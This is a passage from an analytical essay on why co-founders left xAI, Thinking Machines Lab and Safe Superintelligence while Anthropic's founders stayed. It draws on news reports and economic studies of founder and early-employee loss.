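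*Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports Musk's explanation that some people suit the early stage of a company better than the later stages. That may be partly true, but Musk, the only founder who ultimately stayed, had led xAI from the beginning, so if it was badly built, he was partly responsible.

The merger may also explain the departures, because it turned the founders' xAI shares into shares of a company that was about to go public, so they could expect to become rich without staying. Musk also overhauled the management that month, while xAI was behind its rivals in coding. Because all this happened at once, the timing isn't enough to determine why people left.

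xAI survived the loss. In August, Micah Hill-Smith of Artificial Analysis still ranked its best model above Google's. But it has become less of a founder's company. By May a SpaceX senior vice president, Michael Nicolls, was in charge of it, according to The Information, with Musk above him as head of SpaceX. That autumn the group laid off about 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, its image and video tool, as The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reported.

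### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati's five co-founders had all worked at OpenAI while she was a senior executive there. She knew the research well and raised $2 billion from investors within months, but lost four of the five co-founders.

| Co-founder | Left Thinking Machines | Next employer | Time at that employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch | October 2025 | Meta | About 11 months |
| Barret Zoph | January 2026 | OpenAI | Less than six months |
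| Luke Metz | January 2026 | OpenAI | At most about seven months |
| Lilian Weng | July 2026 | OpenAI | No reported departure |

Murati told her staff that she had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct", according to the technology publication Core Memory. Fidji Simo, who hired him at OpenAI, wrote to her own staff that Zoph had told Murati on a Monday that he was thinking of leaving, and that Murati fired him that Wednesday. Simo said that OpenAI didn't share the concerns about his conduct and that she had been working on the hire for several weeks. The accounts differ mainly in emphasis, because Murati could have had a complaint about Zoph while he was also planning to leave. Zoph and the two companies did not comment on the record to Kahn and Goldman, and no public evidence settles the matter.

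Metz and Schoenholz left for OpenAI with Zoph. A former OpenAI researcher who was in touch with Thinking Machines employees told Kahn and Goldman that the departures were about money more than anything else, and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". The researcher also mentioned frustration about what the company was going to build, but said it had eased. At that point Thinking Machines had released one product, a tool for adapting other people's models. All three recruits were to work under Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, either directly or through Zoph. This may reflect a wish to build things people would use, or only the fact that Simo had recruited them.

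All of this comes from a source describing other people's motives, but the explanation is believable. A start-up can offer shares that might eventually be worth billions, while Meta and Google can pay in shares that employees can sell within months. Kahn and Goldman also suggest that young laboratories have trouble getting enough chips, because Nvidia gives priority to customers who buy in bulk.

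Weng gave the fullest account of her reasons for leaving. She wrote that she had been ill more often in the previous seven months than at any other time in her life, and that constant stress and work had taken her "beyond what my health can sustain physically" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*). According to a Chinese report, 爱范儿's *刚刚，北大校友翁荔官宣离职，AI 时代最好的对齐是照顾好自己* (2026), she felt guilty about having to take sick leave while her colleagues rushed to finish Inkling, the company's first model. She had considered a smaller role but decided it wouldn't suit her, because she felt she was failing at a job unless she gave it everything. Murati replied publicly that starting the company together had been precious and that she was glad Weng was putting her health first.

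OpenAI confirmed the next day that Weng was coming back to work on AI that improves AI. Although this looks odd given her letter, a researcher doesn't have to worry about a start-up's investors, hiring and survival, and founders may find it easier to do less at a new employer than at their own company. Her seven months of illness began at about the time Zoph and Metz left. She didn't connect the two, but each departure from a small founding team leaves more work for the others.

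Murati's conduct could have contributed to some of these exits, but she may not be to blame for all of them. As the table shows, Tulloch, Zoph and Metz each left their next employer within a year as well. Researchers with this many offers may move often, whoever is in charge. Three of the four also went back to work for Sam Altman, whom Murati had accused of spreading chaos, which makes the exits harder to explain by the chief executive's character.

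### Safe Superintelligence

Fortune (2024) reported that Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple. Gross became chief executive. According to CTech, Meta tried and failed to buy the company in 2025, then hired Gross.

Sutskever told his team and investors on 3 July that Gross's time at the company had "been winding down" and had officially ended on 29 June. He gave no reason. Sutskever became chief executive and made Levy president. He said the technical team "continues to report to me", so he had already been running the research. His appointment therefore probably affected the researchers less than a new chief executive usually would.

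The loss hasn't put investors off. The company has raised more than $7 billion, and in July 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest and to supply about ten times as much computing power as it had before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). The company had still not released a notable model or paper. One departure from a team of three is very little evidence of how well Sutskever leads, especially since Meta made its bid in the summer of its largest offers.

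### Why Anthropic's founders might have stayed

Anthropic's seven founders have stayed for almost six years, but how remarkable that is depends on how far they decide separately. Suppose each had a 12% chance of leaving in any year, the rate that SignalFire's figures imply for new recruits at DeepMind. If they decided independently, the chance of all seven staying for 5.9 years would be

0.88^(7 × 5.9) ≈ 0.005,

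or about one in 200. If they were so close that they would all stay or all go, there would be only one decision to make each year, and the chance would be

0.88^5.9 ≈ 0.47.

The truth is between these. Two of the seven are siblings, and the seven lose their joint control if too many of them leave, so they certainly don't decide independently. The seven exits from xAI in eight weeks probably weren't independent of each other either.

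Four explanations for the difference between the laboratories seem plausible:

| Laboratory | Earlier work together | Status among the founders | Commercial position | Known conflict with the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, mostly at OpenAI | Similar shareholdings and a shared vote | Very strong by 2025 | None |
| xAI | Some of them | Musk far above the rest | Behind in coding | Musk reportedly pushed several out |
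| Thinking Machines | Yes, at OpenAI | Murati reportedly had the deciding board vote | One small product before July 2026 | A disputed dismissal |
| Safe Superintelligence | Two of the three, at OpenAI | Terms not public | No product | None |

In *The Founder's Dilemmas* (2012), Noam Wasserman reported that each additional friendship within a founding team raised the rate at which co-founders left by nearly 30%, while teams of former colleagues were more stable. Anthropic's founders, who stayed together, were former colleagues, but some were also friends or family. Thinking Machines also had a team of former colleagues and lost most of it. The founders' reasons for leaving their old employer may explain the difference. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* traces Anthropic's founding to a disagreement with OpenAI over safety, whereas Murati's group left OpenAI over several months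 without a common public complaint. However, it is easy to find such a difference after learning which team stayed together.

Dario Amodei owns about as many Anthropic shares as each of the other six founders, so none of them has to feel like his employee. This could make them more willing to stay, but the equal split could also be a result of their getting on well, since people who trust each other find it easier to agree on one. In *The First Deal* (2017), Thomas Hellmann and Wasserman studied 511 young companies and found that those whose founders split the shares equally received lower valuations in their first funding round. Further tests suggested that the equal split was a sign of the kind of team and didn't itself lower the valuation. The study measured funding, not whether the founders stayed, but an equal split could likewise be a sign of a team that would stay together anyway.

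Commercial success gave Anthropic's founders a reason to stay. By late 2025 the company was heading for $9 billion of revenue a year, and a founder would have had to give up a great deal to join a competitor. But success can't explain why no founder left in the first two years, when the company had almost nothing to sell. Thinking Machines lost Tulloch eight months after its launch, but nobody was offering researchers $100 million in 2021 and 2022, when Anthropic was that young. By the time Meta made such offers, Anthropic was already a success, so its founders never had to choose between a struggling start-up and an enormous offer. Success alone didn't keep OpenAI's founding team together. Its co-founders Sutskever, Schulman and Andrej Karpathy left in 2024, when ChatGPT was the most popular AI product in the world.

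Musk's treatment of his co-founders is the best evidence that a leader's conduct affects whether a founding team lasts, because he reportedly forced some of them out himself. The evidence is much weaker for the resignations. Babuschkin and Ba publicly thanked Musk when they left, and Weng parted warmly from Murati, but people tend to be polite when they expect to need each other's goodwill. Anthropic's founders have no known quarrels, though they may just keep them private.

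Anthropic looks favourable on all four counts and xAI looks unfavourable on nearly all, so any one of the four, or luck, could explain the contrast. The two other laboratories don't help much in separating these explanations, because each had an untested business and faced huge offers from richer companies. A laboratory whose founders were close and equal, but whose business was failing while rivals tried to hire those founders, would be more informative. Anthropic might eventually become such a case if its share price fell a long way and stayed low.

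### What young companies lose with a founder

Founders often leave when a company is already in trouble, so several economists have instead studied founders' deaths, which are usually unrelated to the company's performance.

Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide's *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (2013) compared young Norwegian companies whose founder and main owner had died with similar companies whose founder was alive. The founder's death reduced sales by about 60% on average and employment by about 17%. The companies didn't recover in the following years, and the effect was larger when the founder was highly educated.

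Most of these were small businesses that depended on one person. At xAI, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, the dominant founder stayed and the partners left, so a study of early colleagues is more relevant. *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (2023), by Joonkyu Choi, Nathan Goldschlag, John Haltiwanger and colleagues, used employment records to examine what happened to American start-ups when a non-founder who had joined in the first year died prematurely. The death left the company smaller for at least ten years, while the death of someone who had joined later caused only a small, temporary decline. The economists think that early staff hold much of a company's knowledge of how to do its work, which later recruits can't easily replace.

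An earlier version of that research, *Founding Teams and Startup Performance* (2019), found that the damage was greatest where the founding team was small. On that basis, Thinking Machines, with six co-founders, should have suffered more from each departure than xAI, with twelve. But both had hired many other researchers by the time most of their founders left, and Thinking Machines finished its first model after losing three of its co-founders.

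In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018), Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell used American tax and patent records from 1996 to 2012 to follow inventors whose co-inventor had died before old age. Eight years after the death, the surviving inventors earned about 4% less than comparable inventors and had about 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations. The effect came mainly from teams that had worked together closely and often, which suggests that part of a researcher's productivity depends on particular colleagues.

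A planned resignation may harm a laboratory less than an inventor's death, which usually allows no handover. But a co-founder who resigns may take their skills to a competitor, whereas a dead inventor's skills are lost to everyone. If several people leave together, as Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz did, the competitor also gets a group who already know how to work with one another.
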